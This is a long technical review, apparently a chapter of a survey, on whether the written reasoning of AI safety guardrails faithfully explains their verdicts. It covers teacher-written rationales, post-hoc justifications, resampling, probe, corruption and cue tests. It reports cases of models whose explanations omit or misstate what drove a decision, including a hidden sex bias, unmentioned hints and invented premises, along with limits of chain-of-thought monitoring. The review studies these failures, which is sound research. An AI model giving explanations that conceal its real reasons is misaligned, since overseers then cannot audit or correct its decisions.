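An explanation can also report a biased process accurately. Suppose a guardrail writes, "The user is a man asking about a former girlfriend, and men in this position are usually dangerous, so E3 applies," and it would have allowed the same request from a woman. The trace is faithful because the user's sex did affect the decision, but it fails policy grounding because the policy doesn't mention sex. A claim is faithful if it matches what the model does, even when the model is wrong to do it. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), which tests whether models can say how they use images and text, calls this kind of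 standard "behavioral rather than normative".

Mayne and colleagues found the opposite in GPT-5.2. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Most readers would prefer the model's stated principle to the guardrail's remark about men, but only the remark would help a developer find the bias.

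### The argument of Barez and colleagues

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a much-discussed position paper that first appeared in July 2025, Barez, Wu and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer unless someone also verifies it. They do not want developers to stop using chains of thought for communication or monitoring.

In the November 2026 revision, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate how many researchers rely on unverified chains. GPT-4o classified 1,000 papers that use chains of thought and judged that 21.7% built a method or safety argument that would fail if the chains were unfaithful. This figure is rough, since the team's own hand labels for 100 of the papers were within one level of GPT-4o's on a five-level scale 80% of the time.

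Barez and colleagues require each step to be relevant and the conclusion to depend on the reasoning. They count a statement as irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. They expect this to happen often because a language model can reach one answer by several internal routes. In their example, a model still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12". But the deletion does not prove that the step had no influence when it was there, because another route could produce the same answer without it.

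Acknowledgement corresponds to what they call completeness, which means that the reasoning should disclose every critical cause of the conclusion, though not every internal computation. They cite experiments, covered in a later section, in which models followed a hint in the prompt and usually did not mention it. They also argue that the problem is fundamental, because a language model processes many things in parallel and a single line of argument can describe only some of them.

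Policy grounding and entailment both fall under soundness, which means following standards of correct reasoning such as logic or legal rules. The 2025 version required a faithful explanation to be "procedurally correct" as well as accurate, which would have excluded the guardrail's accurate statement of its bias. The revision says that soundness is "not a strict requirement", because the model can itself reason incorrectly. But it still describes all the criteria as jointly necessary, which is hard to reconcile with making soundness optional.

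The main reply, from Zaman and Srivastava (2025) in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, is that an explanation can be incomplete and still faithful. Any account in words has to compress the computation, so omitting a hint does not prove that the account misrepresents the model. In their experiments, hints changed answers partly by changing the reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentioned them. Similarly, when the guardrail responds to "without a key" by writing about risk, its trace omits the phrase but still determines the verdict. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a model that used the hint and did not say so from one that used several routes to its answer and described one that did not involve the hint.

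Others ask whether the standard is too high. In *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that an influential 2023 study refuted only the naive view that the question affects the answer solely through the reasoning. METR, which evaluates AI models, compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that a model uses for memory and planning in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). On this view, a monitor can learn a lot from the scratchpad even if it omits some steps, and most safety analyses may not need a complete record.

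Barez and colleagues accept part of this. They describe a chain that leaves out a shortcut as "lossy, not false" and useful once someone has validated it. The remaining disagreement is over explanations that omit a cause that changes the answer. Barez and colleagues consider these unfaithful, while Zaman and Srivastava would first ask whether the rest of the reasoning contributed to the answer.

How much the omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A policy writer can learn whether E3 affected the verdict from a trace that omits "without a key", but a user who appeals can't learn from it that rewording the request would have been enough to get it through. Jacovi and Goldberg's graded standard allows for this difference because it requires an explanation to be faithful enough for a particular use. A developer who adopts the standard has to name the use first, then test the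 premises that use relies on.

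## Explanations written when the answer is already known

Some explanations are written after the answer is already known. A larger model may have been given the correct label when it wrote the guardrail's training text, a moderation system may generate reasons only after the verdict, or a separate component may turn a finished decision into prose. Such explanations can still be accurate, but when a trace gives reasons and then ends in "E3 applies", that order is not evidence that the reasons came before the verdict.

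### Training text written from the label

Most moderation datasets contain labels but no reasoning, so a developer who wants a guardrail to reason needs another source of examples. A common solution is to give a larger model, the teacher, the content and its correct label, and ask it for an argument that ends in that label. The guardrail then learns to imitate the argument. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) publishes the full prompt for one such teacher.

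Six students labelled 1,275 prompts for this project and wrote a sentence on what each user wanted. The researchers wanted difficult prompts, so they took them from an older dataset, WildGuardMix, and kept only those that a group of small classifiers rated between 35% and 65% likely to be harmful.

The teacher received each prompt with its label and had to justify the label in a reasoning field. The researchers told it not to mention there that it knew the answer, though it could do so in its native thinking. They then deleted the native thinking and trained a smaller model on the rest, so the smaller model would not have seen any thought such as "the label is harmful, so I need an argument for that".

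GuardReasoner was also trained on text that GPT-4o wrote after being given the correct labels. The instructions Liu and colleagues list for GPT-4o do not include hiding the label, but the finished text still presents the label as a conclusion.

One of Ferrao and colleagues' experiments suggests that the teacher readily argues for whichever label it is given. They ran the same teacher on the same prompts, once with WildGuardMix's labels and once with the students'. The two sets of labels differ on 27.5% of the prompts, and for those the teacher had to argue for "harmful" in one run and "unharmful" in the other. The guardrail trained on the students' labels had an average F1 of 0.811, compared with 0.800 for the one trained on WildGuardMix's.

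The teacher's text therefore fails the test of acknowledgement by design, because the label determined the teacher's verdict and the text is not allowed to mention the label. Ferrao and colleagues write that these rationales are useful for training but are not "faithful reconstructions" of the teacher's internal reasoning.

### Why developers supply the label

A teacher model that isn't shown the correct label will sometimes argue for the wrong verdict, especially on hard prompts. Discarding those examples removes many of the cases where the guardrail most needs training. If the developer instead keeps the reasoning and attaches the correct label, the verdict contradicts the argument, and a guardrail trained on many such examples could learn to ignore its own reasoning. Showing the teacher the label avoids this, so it may strengthen the connection between the guardrail's reasoning and its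 verdict, even though the teacher's text is unfaithful.

ARBITER, the guardrail that compares a safe and an unsafe reading, shows how hard it is to keep the correct label from influencing the reasoning. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* objects that a teacher with the label writes "reasoning that supports a predetermined decision", so ARBITER's base model writes both readings and the deliberation from the prompt alone. But in the training text, the correct label determines the word after the deliberation, which names the winning reading. If the deliberation favours the wrong reading, the example contradicts itself. To counter this, the developers add a training term that pulls the model's internal representation of the deliberation towards the reading that matches the label, so the label still influences the reasoning, but later in the process.

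### What the guardrail can learn from it

The trained guardrail is in a different position from its teacher. Nobody gives it the label, so its trace could be a faithful account of its own decision even though the teacher's text was not. Let p(y | x) be the share of human labellers who would give the input x the label y, and let T(r | x, y) be the probability that the teacher writes the trace r when it has that label. A guardrail that imitated the training data perfectly would produce traces and verdicts with the probability:

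P(r, y | x) = p(y | x) · T(r | x, y)

The labels in the training data were chosen before the explanations were written, but the guardrail writes its trace before giving its verdict. The same joint distribution over labels and explanations can describe both orders. Suppose 70% of labellers would flag the lease request. A perfect imitator would write a trace about risk 70% of the time and a trace about the lease 30% of the time. After either trace, its verdict would be almost certain.

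This rewards the guardrail for using its trace during training. When a request is hard, the label is difficult to predict from the request alone, but the teacher's argument always points to it, so a model that infers the label from the trace will make better predictions. When a request is easy, the reward for using the trace is weak because the model can already predict the label from the request.

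Even if the verdict depends on the trace, the guardrail may have picked which verdict to argue for before writing the first word. The trace would then not explain why the guardrail began arguing that the content was risky. Training on label-conditioned text is compatible with all these possibilities, and only tests on the trained model can distinguish them.

Ferrao and colleagues found some suggestive cases in a simpler classifier, which they trained to write the user's intent and then a label. One user had asked, "Are you allowed to tell me instructions about illegal activities?" The classifier described the intent as "Ask about instructions for illegal activities" and labelled the question harmful. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, wrote the same description with "on" instead of "for", but correctly labelled the question safe. The second model corrected 71 of the first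 one's false alarms on one test set, and in six of these the two models' descriptions closely matched.

The researchers conclude that the first classifier let alarming keywords override its own description of the user's goal. But the classifier may instead have used the description and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. To tell which happened, an experimenter would have to change only the description and keep the model and the request fixed. The team did something similar when it built training pairs for another model. It fixed an intent and asked the classifier for the label again, but it used the results as training data rather than to measure the description's effect.

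### Rewarding only the verdict

Reinforcement learning can teach a guardrail to reason without showing the correct label to the model that writes the reasoning. In one of Ferrao and colleagues' experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered each training prompt 16 times, each time writing its reasoning, the user's intent and a label. An answer received the full reward if its label and format were both correct, and no reward if its label was wrong.

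The label still influences the traces, because training makes traces that precede a correct verdict more likely. As with OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, a bad argument for the right verdict receives the same reward as a good one. If the trace has no effect on the verdict, the reward does not favor accurate traces over inaccurate ones.

The same Llama model went through several kinds of training, with these average F1 scores on five test sets:

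| Training method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Imitating human-written intents and labels | 0.792 |
| Imitating a teacher that had the label | 0.820 |
| Reward for format and label | 0.818 |
| Reward for format, label and intent | 0.836 |

Imitating the teacher gave almost the same accuracy as rewarding only the format and label, so a developer could choose between the two methods based on how faithful their explanations are, which F1 scores don't measure.

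The extra reward in the last row comes from another language model, which compares the stated intent with the human-written one. Ferrao and colleagues call this "intent faithfulness", but it measures how accurately the sentence describes the user's intent, not whether it reflects how the guardrail reached its verdict. A guardrail could describe the tenant's goal perfectly and still base its verdict on the words "without a key". On 100 test comparisons, the judging model agreed with a human expert 74% of the time about whether to reject an intent.

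### Asking for reasons after the verdict

Some systems generate the explanation only after the verdict is final. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave models posts from the social network Bluesky together with its moderation policy, which they divided into 177 rules. Each model first returned a label and a confidence score. Later in the same conversation, the researchers asked it for a two- or three-sentence explanation and exact quotations from the policy.

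In the second prompt, the researchers ask the model to justify its decision without describing how it reached it: "Do not describe your reasoning process or alternatives you considered." They compared Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 most closely. Both are reasoning models that could think for up to 3,000 tokens before the verdict, but the analysis of their judgement relies on the quotations they gave afterwards.

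Across 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, Gemma left about 50% of the rules unquoted and Qwen about 48%. The two models quoted the rules with similar frequency when they gave a post the same label (rank correlation 0.82), but less so when their labels differed (0.58). Majumdar and colleagues take the quotations as evidence of which rules the models rely on, and the lower correlation as a sign that the models interpret the policy differently.

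The quotations would probably diverge in this way even if they had not influenced the decisions, because Bluesky's policy has separate rules for each label. A model that has to justify labelling an image "porn" will quote the rules on porn, and one that has to justify "sexual" will quote the rules on sexually suggestive content, whatever led them to choose those labels.

Changing the policy provides better evidence of what the models use. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged, so the policy text does affect some verdicts. But 95% to 96% of a model's predictions stayed the same whether the researchers gave it more or less of the policy, though many of those posts were probably easy. If a model reaches the same verdict without a section of the policy, it did not need that section, even though a quotation from it may support the verdict.

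Such a justification can still help a moderator judge whether the policy supports the decision, since anyone can check a quoted rule against the post. For the lease request, quoting E3 would let a moderator argue about whether changed locks are a sign of risk, but the quotation alone would not show whether E3 affected the verdict.

### Rebuilding text from internal states

LR-Guard reasons in its internal states at 32 learned tokens, and its reconstruction adapter turns those states into text only on request, after the verdict. The main advantage is speed. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* reports that LR-Guard takes about 0.5 seconds per request and ARBITER takes 9.8 seconds, when each handles one request at a time. Rebuilding the text brings LR-Guard's time to 2.8 seconds.

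ARBITER is also LR-Guard's teacher, and the adapter learns to reproduce the text that ARBITER wrote for the same prompt. This training also adjusts the classifier's internal states so that they retain information the adapter needs, which gives some reason to expect a connection between the states and the text.

To check the rebuilt text, one annotator compared it with ARBITER's on 100 prompts, half of them safe and half unsafe. The annotator judged whether each part kept the essential reasoning:

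| Result | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Safe reading preserved | 89% |
| Unsafe reading preserved | 95% |
| Deliberation preserved | 84% |
| All three preserved | 72% |
| Deliberation agrees with LR-Guard's verdict | 85% |

In 15 of the 100 cases, an auditor would have read reasoning that did not support the verdict it was meant to explain. Given the sample size, the true rate of agreement between reasoning and verdict could plausibly be between 77% and 91%, and a second annotator might have judged some cases differently.

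The training procedure may contribute to the mismatch. When ARBITER reaches the wrong verdict on a training prompt, the developers stop the classifier from imitating ARBITER's deliberation and verdict. They describe no such exception for the adapter, so the adapter could learn to write arguments for verdicts that the classifier has learned not to give.

The other four rows show how well LR-Guard reproduces the text ARBITER would have written. This is useful to someone who wants ARBITER's style of analysis with less compute, but ARBITER is a separate model that reaches its own verdict. The adapter can also access the prompt through the classifier's stored computation, and both guardrails are built on the same Llama model. The adapter could therefore imitate ARBITER's text well from the prompt while making little use of the states behind LR-Guard's decision.

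The developers tested whether the internal states affect the verdict by replacing the states at the 32 token positions with those from another prompt. On average, states from a prompt with the same correct label raised the probability of that label, and states from a prompt with the opposite label generally lowered it. The states therefore influence the decision, but the experiment did not examine the rebuilt text.

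A further test could combine the two by giving the lease request the internal states from a request about stealing a car, then asking the adapter for an explanation. If the verdict changed but the adapter still wrote the same text about the tenant and the locks, the explanation would be based on the prompt rather than on the states that changed the verdict.

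## Whether the verdict depends on the reasoning

Researchers test whether a verdict depends on the reasoning by interfering with what the guardrail writes, or by examining the model's internal states while it writes. The findings of two guardrail projects from 2026 seem to conflict. Na concludes that a guardrail's verdict is fixed before it reasons, whereas Kazemi Rad and colleagues found that reasoning often changed the verdicts of their guardrail, AdaGuard.

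### Four kinds of test

Many current tests are based on a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues, who cut chains of thought short or altered their steps and checked whether the answer changed. Researchers now use four main methods, and in each, the answer can stay the same even when it depends on the reasoning.

| Test | What the experimenter does | Why a stable result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Gets a verdict without any reasoning | The model may reach the same verdict by another route |
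| Resampling | Has the model write new reasoning for the same input | The new reasoning may make the same argument |
| Corruption | Edits the reasoning or inserts a false step | The model may correct the error, or a second cause may be enough for the verdict |
| Early reading | Estimates the verdict from internal states before the reasoning ends | The estimate may reflect the topic rather than the decision |

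Researchers can remove the reasoning at test time or from training. At test time, they can make a trained guardrail answer without reasoning. This shows what the trace adds for that guardrail, although a model trained only with reasoning may do badly without it. Or they can train a second guardrail that never learns to reason, which shows whether accurate labels require reasoning but compares two different models.

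Corrupting the reasoning trace fits the definition of dependence most closely because it changes the trace's content but not the request. Removing the trace also removes the extra computation the model does while writing it.

### LeanGuard and its comparison

Na tested GuardReasoner's recipe, in which a model learns from GPT-4o's reasoning as well as from labels. Na trained two guardrails from the same 1.24-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 127,465 examples, one to write the reasoning and then the verdict, and the other to write only the verdict. Both went through the data once, with the same optimiser and schedule, and Na repeated each run with three random seeds. The scores are F1 averaged over three tasks: detecting harmful requests, harmful replies and refusals.

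| Base model | Parameters | With reasoning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5 | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

The last row is LeanGuard, the guardrail Na released. It is an encoder, which reads the whole text at once and outputs labels without generating any text, and it needs about a hundredth of the reasoning guardrail's compute. Na gives the T5 result less weight because the gap may come from exposure bias, which arises because a model trained on reference text has to continue from its own output when it is used.

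On the Llama base, the difference of 0.07 points is well within the variation between seeds, so reasoning brought no measurable gain, though the comparison could have missed a benefit of a few tenths of a point. Na extends the conclusion to models with 3 billion parameters, but the evidence there is weaker because it compares the released GuardReasoner-3B, which scores 82.50, with LeanGuard, which differs in architecture and pretraining as well as in reasoning.

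Other guardrails also reach good accuracy without writing out their reasoning when they classify content. CoLaGuard, from *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026), learns from written rationales but does not produce them when it screens content. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* reports that LR-Guard, which reasons in its internal states, had a higher F1 in six of nine comparisons than its teacher ARBITER, which writes its reasoning out.

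None of this shows whether a guardrail that writes out its reasoning uses it to reach a verdict. Two guardrails that each classify 85 of 100 requests correctly could disagree on as many as 30 of them. They could also have the same accuracy even if one relied entirely on its reasoning traces and the other produced none. Na therefore ran further tests on the reasoning guardrail itself.

### Why a stable verdict may still depend on the trace

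In the first of these tests, the guardrail generated several new traces for each input, and Na took a majority vote of the verdicts. The verdict changed on 5.08% of inputs. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports a similar test of GuardReasoner-VL, a 3-billion-parameter guardrail for images and text. New traces changed 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% on images. Na takes these low rates as a sign that the reasoning may largely justify a decision the model has already made.

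A guardrail that relied completely on its reasoning could produce the same figures if it wrote the same argument each time. Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's flat and steal her laptop. Every trace would cite E1 and every verdict would be "violates", whether or not the guardrail used the trace. If new traces reach a different conclusion on only 5% of inputs, a guardrail that copies its verdict from the trace will change its verdict only on those inputs. The flip rate therefore means little unless the experimenter also measures how often the argument changed.

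Resampling has a different weakness on borderline requests, where the rate at which verdicts differ doesn't show whether they depend on the trace. The two guardrails described in the first section write the same mix of traces about risk and about the lease. The first guardrail's verdict nearly always follows its trace, while the trace has no effect on the second's verdict. In both guardrails, two sampled verdicts will differ about 35% of the time.

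An experimenter could tell these guardrails apart by grouping the sampled traces by argument. The first guardrail would answer "violates" after 95% of the traces about risk and 5% of those about the lease, while the second would do so after 77% of both. Because the request stays the same and the traces differ only through random draws, any difference in verdict rates between the two groups must be an effect of the traces' text.

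Majority voting also hides some of the variation. If 80% of a guardrail's traces for a request lead to "violates" and the rest lead to "allowed", a vote over five traces will still come out as "violates" 94% of the time.

The resampling test also doesn't measure how often reasoning changes a model's first-glance verdict, which Na defines as the verdict the model would give from the input alone. Na concludes that reasoning overturns this verdict on only about 5% of inputs, but the test compares only verdicts reached after reasoning. A guardrail's first-glance verdict on the lease request might be "allowed", yet it might reach "violates" every time it reasons. Resampling would then find no changes, even though reasoning had overturned the first-glance verdict in every run.

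The image result could even be evidence that the verdict depends on the reasoning. Na found that GuardReasoner-VL directs almost none of its attention (the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens) to the image when it produces the verdict. Na suggests that the guardrail perceives images poorly. But if the verdict step draws little from the image directly, most of the image information it uses must come through other tokens, possibly those of the reasoning trace.

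### Reading the verdict before the reasoning ends

Na's other test used a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from a model's internal states. Na trained the probe on the model's state at the verdict, then applied it to earlier states in the trace. The probe's confidence in the harmful label was about 0.67 both near the start of the trace and at the verdict. Na concludes that the verdict is "fixed before the chain is written".

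The earliest state comes from a token inside the trace, so the probe cannot show what the model had decided before it began to write. A confidence of 0.67 is also surprisingly low for a settled decision, since Na reports in the same work that the reasoning guardrail's own scores cluster near 0 and 1. A probe that gives 0.67 at the verdict is probably measuring something less specific, such as how dangerous the topic looks. The lease request could look equally dangerous throughout the trace, even before the model had reached a verdict.

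*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that even an accurate probe would not show that the model uses the decoded information. A probe can also pick up the word that the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe for the final answer did no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion, but scored 0.857 one token before.

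How early a decision becomes readable varies with the task. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model that chooses whether to act or abstain, and measured readability by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance). AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three quarters of the reasoning, no better than a prediction from the text alone, and rose to 0.976 only at the end. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that models' answers were often readable from the start on easier questions, whereas on harder ones they became readable as the reasoning progressed.

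Intervening on a model's internal states can show whether an early signal affects its answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a probe could predict answers from internal states before any reasoning began. When the researchers pushed the states along the direction the probe had found, the models changed their answers. Some then invented premises to support the new answers, and others wrote reasoning that did not support them. This is much better evidence of an early decision than the probe's predictions alone, at least for the models and questions in that study.

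Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, also found that correlation inside a model is a poor guide to influence. They decomposed internal states into features, which are patterns that each tend to represent one concept. They compared the features active when a model answers directly with those active when it answers after reasoning, and then deleted the shared features from the direct run. Their measure is the resulting fall in the answer's probability:

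Δp = P(answer | original state) − P(answer | state without the shared features)

Deleting the shared features lowered the probability almost as much as deleting an equal number of the most active features, while deleting random other features had almost no effect. But the amount of overlap hardly predicted how much the probability fell. Examples with above-median overlap were only 8% more likely than average to show an above-median effect.

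However, Δp does not measure how much the answer depends on the written reasoning, because Wang and colleagues deleted features without changing the text. They also kept only cases in which the direct and reasoned answers agreed. If a model produces its answer from the question alone, without using the written reasoning, both runs will contain the features that produce the answer, and Δp can still be high.

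A more direct method is to interrupt the reasoning and demand a verdict. Chegini and colleagues stopped models after each token and read off the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless message, this probability rose from 9% at the start of the reasoning to 99% at the end. The average probability also rose steadily for harmless items that a model went on to flag, including in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model they had trained on GuardReasoner's data, the same data Na used.

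A rising probability is hard to reconcile with a verdict fixed in advance. But false alarms are by definition cases where the probability ended high, so looking only at them favours rising curves. The result shows that reasoning can move a guardrail towards a verdict, but not how often it does.

### Comparing each verdict with an immediate one

Chegini and colleagues also ran their trained Llama model on nine test sets, once with reasoning and once with an immediate verdict. Average accuracy rose from 76.9% to 80.6% with reasoning, but this modest gain conceals large changes in both directions:

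| Test set | Immediate verdict | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation set | 66.6% | 81.4% |
| ToxicChat | 86.7% | 92.6% |
| HarmBench responses | 83.4% | 70.9% |
| XSTest responses | 95.7% | 84.8% |

An accuracy change of almost 15 points means that at least that share of verdicts changed, so reasoning changed about 15% or more of the verdicts on OpenAI's set and at least 12% on HarmBench. Part of the difference may arise because the training examples all contained reasoning, which makes giving an immediate verdict an unfamiliar task. The figures are still well above the 5% that Na found by resampling, which is expected if the model tends to reach the same verdict each time it reasons.

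The recall results also suggest that reasoning affects the verdict. At a 1% false-positive rate, Na measured a recall of 44.8% for LeanGuard and 10.1% for the reasoning guardrail, but the two models also differ in size and architecture. The comparison by Chegini and colleagues is more informative because it tested the same model with and without reasoning. Recall fell from 40.0% without reasoning to 13.8% with it.

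Both works attribute the low recall to reasoning that pushes the guardrail's scores towards 0 and 1. If they are right, the trace influences the output and doesn't just justify it. This influence may come mainly from a closing sentence such as "E3 applies", which makes "violates" almost certain however unsure the model was beforehand.

### AdaGuard's reward for useful reasoning

Na suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to improve results, and predicts that reasoning would help more with policies that combine rules or take several steps to apply. The entry policy is a small example, since E3 overrides E2. AdaGuard's tests come closer to these conditions because the guardrail has to apply written policies it did not see in training.

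AdaGuard's training also includes a removal test. In automatic mode, the model chooses which policies to reason about. Whenever it reasons, the training software asks the same model for a second verdict on the same input and policy, this time without reasoning. The reward depends on both verdicts:

| Verdict without reasoning | Verdict after reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.5 |
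| Right | Right | +1.0 if the pair has a "difficult" label, otherwise +0.8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.25 |

The model's reward is highest when its reasoning corrects a wrong verdict and lowest when it turns a correct verdict into a wrong one. When the verdict is right both with and without the reasoning, the reasoning made no difference to the label, and on easy pairs the model receives a small penalty for writing it.

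A second language model grades each trace from 1 to 5, and the grade scales the reward. A top grade raises the reward for a repair from 1.5 to 2.25. A high grade does not raise the reward when the reasoning was unnecessary, because otherwise the model could get a higher reward for well-written reasoning about easy cases than for skipping it. A high grade also does not reduce the penalty for a wrong verdict.

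The comparison with an immediate verdict kept AdaGuard selective about when to reason. When Kazemi Rad and colleagues left it out, the model soon reasoned about nearly every policy. With the comparison but without the grades, the model reasoned about 25% of policies and had an F1 of 78.1. Adding the grades raised these figures to 37% and 80.0, about the same F1 as reasoning every time.

Near the end of training, on policies where the Gemma version chose to reason, reasoning corrected about 23% of the verdicts and made about 17% wrong that had been right. For a version built on a small Nemotron model, the figures were 20% and 18%. The verdicts with and without reasoning therefore differed in roughly two out of five cases. Na's argument about first-glance verdicts requires this comparison, which gives a very different result.

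Chance could account for much of that difference, however. The software draws the two verdicts independently, and the model rates these policies as hard. If the model were right 60% of the time and the trace had no effect, 24% of the pairs would look like repairs and 24% like breaks. The evidence for an effect is therefore the surplus of repairs over breaks, which is about six points for Gemma and two for Nemotron. Comparing pairs of immediate verdicts would show how much of the rest is random.

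The finished guardrail's scores show a similar pattern of small average gains and larger changes underneath. These are F1 scores for the Gemma version:

| Test set | No reasoning | Always reasoning | Selective reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tasks | 89.3 | 89.7 | 90.3 |
| Policies not seen in training | 86.6 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| XSTest | 87.3 | 91.7 | 90.0 |
| SORRY-Bench | 92.9 | 89.6 | 95.8 |

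Gaps of less than a point in the first row may be noise. Reasoning improved results by more than four points on XSTest, which checks for exaggerated caution, but reasoning on every input made results worse on SORRY-Bench. Selective reasoning may do best overall because it avoids some cases where a long trace leads the model away from a correct verdict.

How much reasoning helps depends on how hard the policy is. Reasoning barely changed F1 on easy policies, but on hard ones it added seven to nine points for Gemma at earlier stages of training and raised the fully trained Nemotron version's F1 from 21.8 to 44.9. An average over mostly easy items, like those from the benchmarks in Na's comparison, could miss an effect this large.

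These results concern only the presence of reasoning. A guardrail could benefit from writing at length even if its verdict doesn't depend on what the reasoning says. To test whether the content matters, an experimenter has to change it and check whether the verdict changes.

### Inserting a false step

Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, inserted a false step halfway through Qwen3-4B's reasoning about whether to help with music requests. They had another model write the requests, some harmless and some that broke rules on harm or hate. For harmless requests, the false step read, "This is a violative request. Therefore, I should not answer."

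In one case, Qwen was listing songs by Queen and Led Zeppelin for a user who wanted classic rock recommendations, but switched to refusing after the inserted step. In another, where a user wanted a playlist for a bar crawl, Qwen responded to the inserted step by noting that a playlist was a common request, then went back to choosing music.

Li and colleagues followed what happened inside the model with a method they call Concept Walk. They first averaged the model's internal states over unsafe prompts and over matching safe prompts. The difference between the averages gives a direction, v, that represents safety concerns. For each step s of the reasoning, they averaged the states over its tokens to get h(s), and calculated how closely this pointed in the same direction:

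α(s) = cos(h(s), v)

In cases that Li and colleagues call hard, the false step changed α for many steps afterwards. In easy cases, α jumped briefly and then returned to its earlier course. The researchers conclude that reasoning contributes to the decision in hard cases and is mostly decorative in easy ones.

The conclusion is partly circular because a case counts as hard if changing the reasoning changes the outcome. Most people would find a request for classic rock no harder to judge than one for bar-crawl music. The new finding is that the internal signal stays shifted when the outcome changes. Even this has a simple explanation, since a model that goes on to write about refusing will have internal states typical of refusal. The samples were also small, especially for requests that broke the rules.

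Still, the classic rock case shows that one sentence in the trace can change a safety decision while the request stays the same. The bar-crawl case is harder to interpret, because a model that rejects a false step may not be using its reasoning, or it may be reasoning well enough to detect the mistake.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) ran a much larger test of this kind on 12 open reasoning models. For 7,186 problems in areas such as mathematics, code and law, they had OpenAI's o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. They placed the argument at the start of the model's thinking and let the model continue. They counted only cases in which the argument opposed the conclusion the model had reached without it.

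A model passes on a problem if it meets three conditions:

- Its original reasoning and answer agree with each other.
- After the insertion, its reasoning and answer still form a consistent line, or the model points out the flaw that made it change course.
- The insertion changes the conclusion of its reasoning, its answer, or both.

The models failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly because they were inconsistent after the insertion and less often because the insertion had no influence. The false arguments therefore usually affected something the models wrote, though not always the final answer.

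A model can fail even when it handles the problem well. Suppose a guardrail that would flag the lease request receives an inserted argument that E2 settles the matter. If it returned to "violates" without explanation, it would fail for inconsistency. If it wrote that the argument overlooks E3 and flagged the request again, a developer would be glad, but the guardrail would still fail because neither its conclusion nor its verdict would have changed.

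The pass rate ranged from 24% for code and 28% for mathematics to 70% for legal questions, probably the closest of the seven tasks to applying a moderation policy. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning reduced the pass rate in two model families, from 60.1% to 46.3% in one and from 61.4% to 50.9% in the other. Han and colleagues suggest that rewards for format and correct answers do little to keep a model's answer connected to its reasoning. Several guardrails, including Safety Reasoner, were trained with rewards for correct labels.

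The gpt-oss models, from which OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard, were among the lowest scorers, with the smaller passing in 32.1% of cases and the larger in 27.5%. They often abandoned the inserted argument without identifying its flaw, and they were more likely than most other models to change the conclusion of their reasoning but keep the original answer. OpenAI's later training may have changed this behaviour in the safeguard versions, which Han and colleagues did not test. A developer could check by giving gpt-oss-safeguard the lease request with a trace that favours the tenant and seeing whether the verdict changes to "allowed".

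## Whether the explanation names what moved the verdict

A verdict can depend on a written trace even when the trace omits the detail that prompted its reasoning. Researchers look for such omissions with a cue test, in which they add an irrelevant detail (called a cue here and a hint in many papers) and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, they check whether the explanation mentions the cue. The main experiments used exam questions or comparisons of two texts rather than safety classification, so their results apply to guardrails only by analogy.

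### How a cue test works

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they gave models reasoning problems with a built-in bias, such as an answer attributed to an authority or a pattern in the position of the correct answers. The biases shifted the models' answers, but the models did not mention the biases in their chains of thought.

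In a cue test, the experimenter plants one of the causes and so knows something that a complete explanation would have to include.

Suppose an experimenter has 200 requests that a guardrail allows, and adds the same sentence to each: "Another moderator thinks this violates the policy." The guardrail now flags 40 of them, and 10 of those 40 traces mention the other moderator. The acknowledgement rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. (These figures are invented.)

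Some of the 40 verdicts may have changed by chance, because a guardrail that samples its output can give different verdicts on the same request. If 10 of the 200 requests would have switched anyway, the cue caused only about 30 changes, and there was no influence to report in the traces for the rest. The rate among those 30 would then be about 33%.

Studies also use different denominators. Some count only explanations for answers that the cue changed, while others count every explanation. The same model can therefore get a much lower rate in one study than in another.

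### Judges that explain after deciding

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as judges that pick the better of two texts. Six models judged 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The prompt included a one-sentence cue about each text, for example that it was written in 2025 or in 1950. Other cues concerned the text's source and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Each model judged every pair twice, with the cues swapped between the same two texts the second time.

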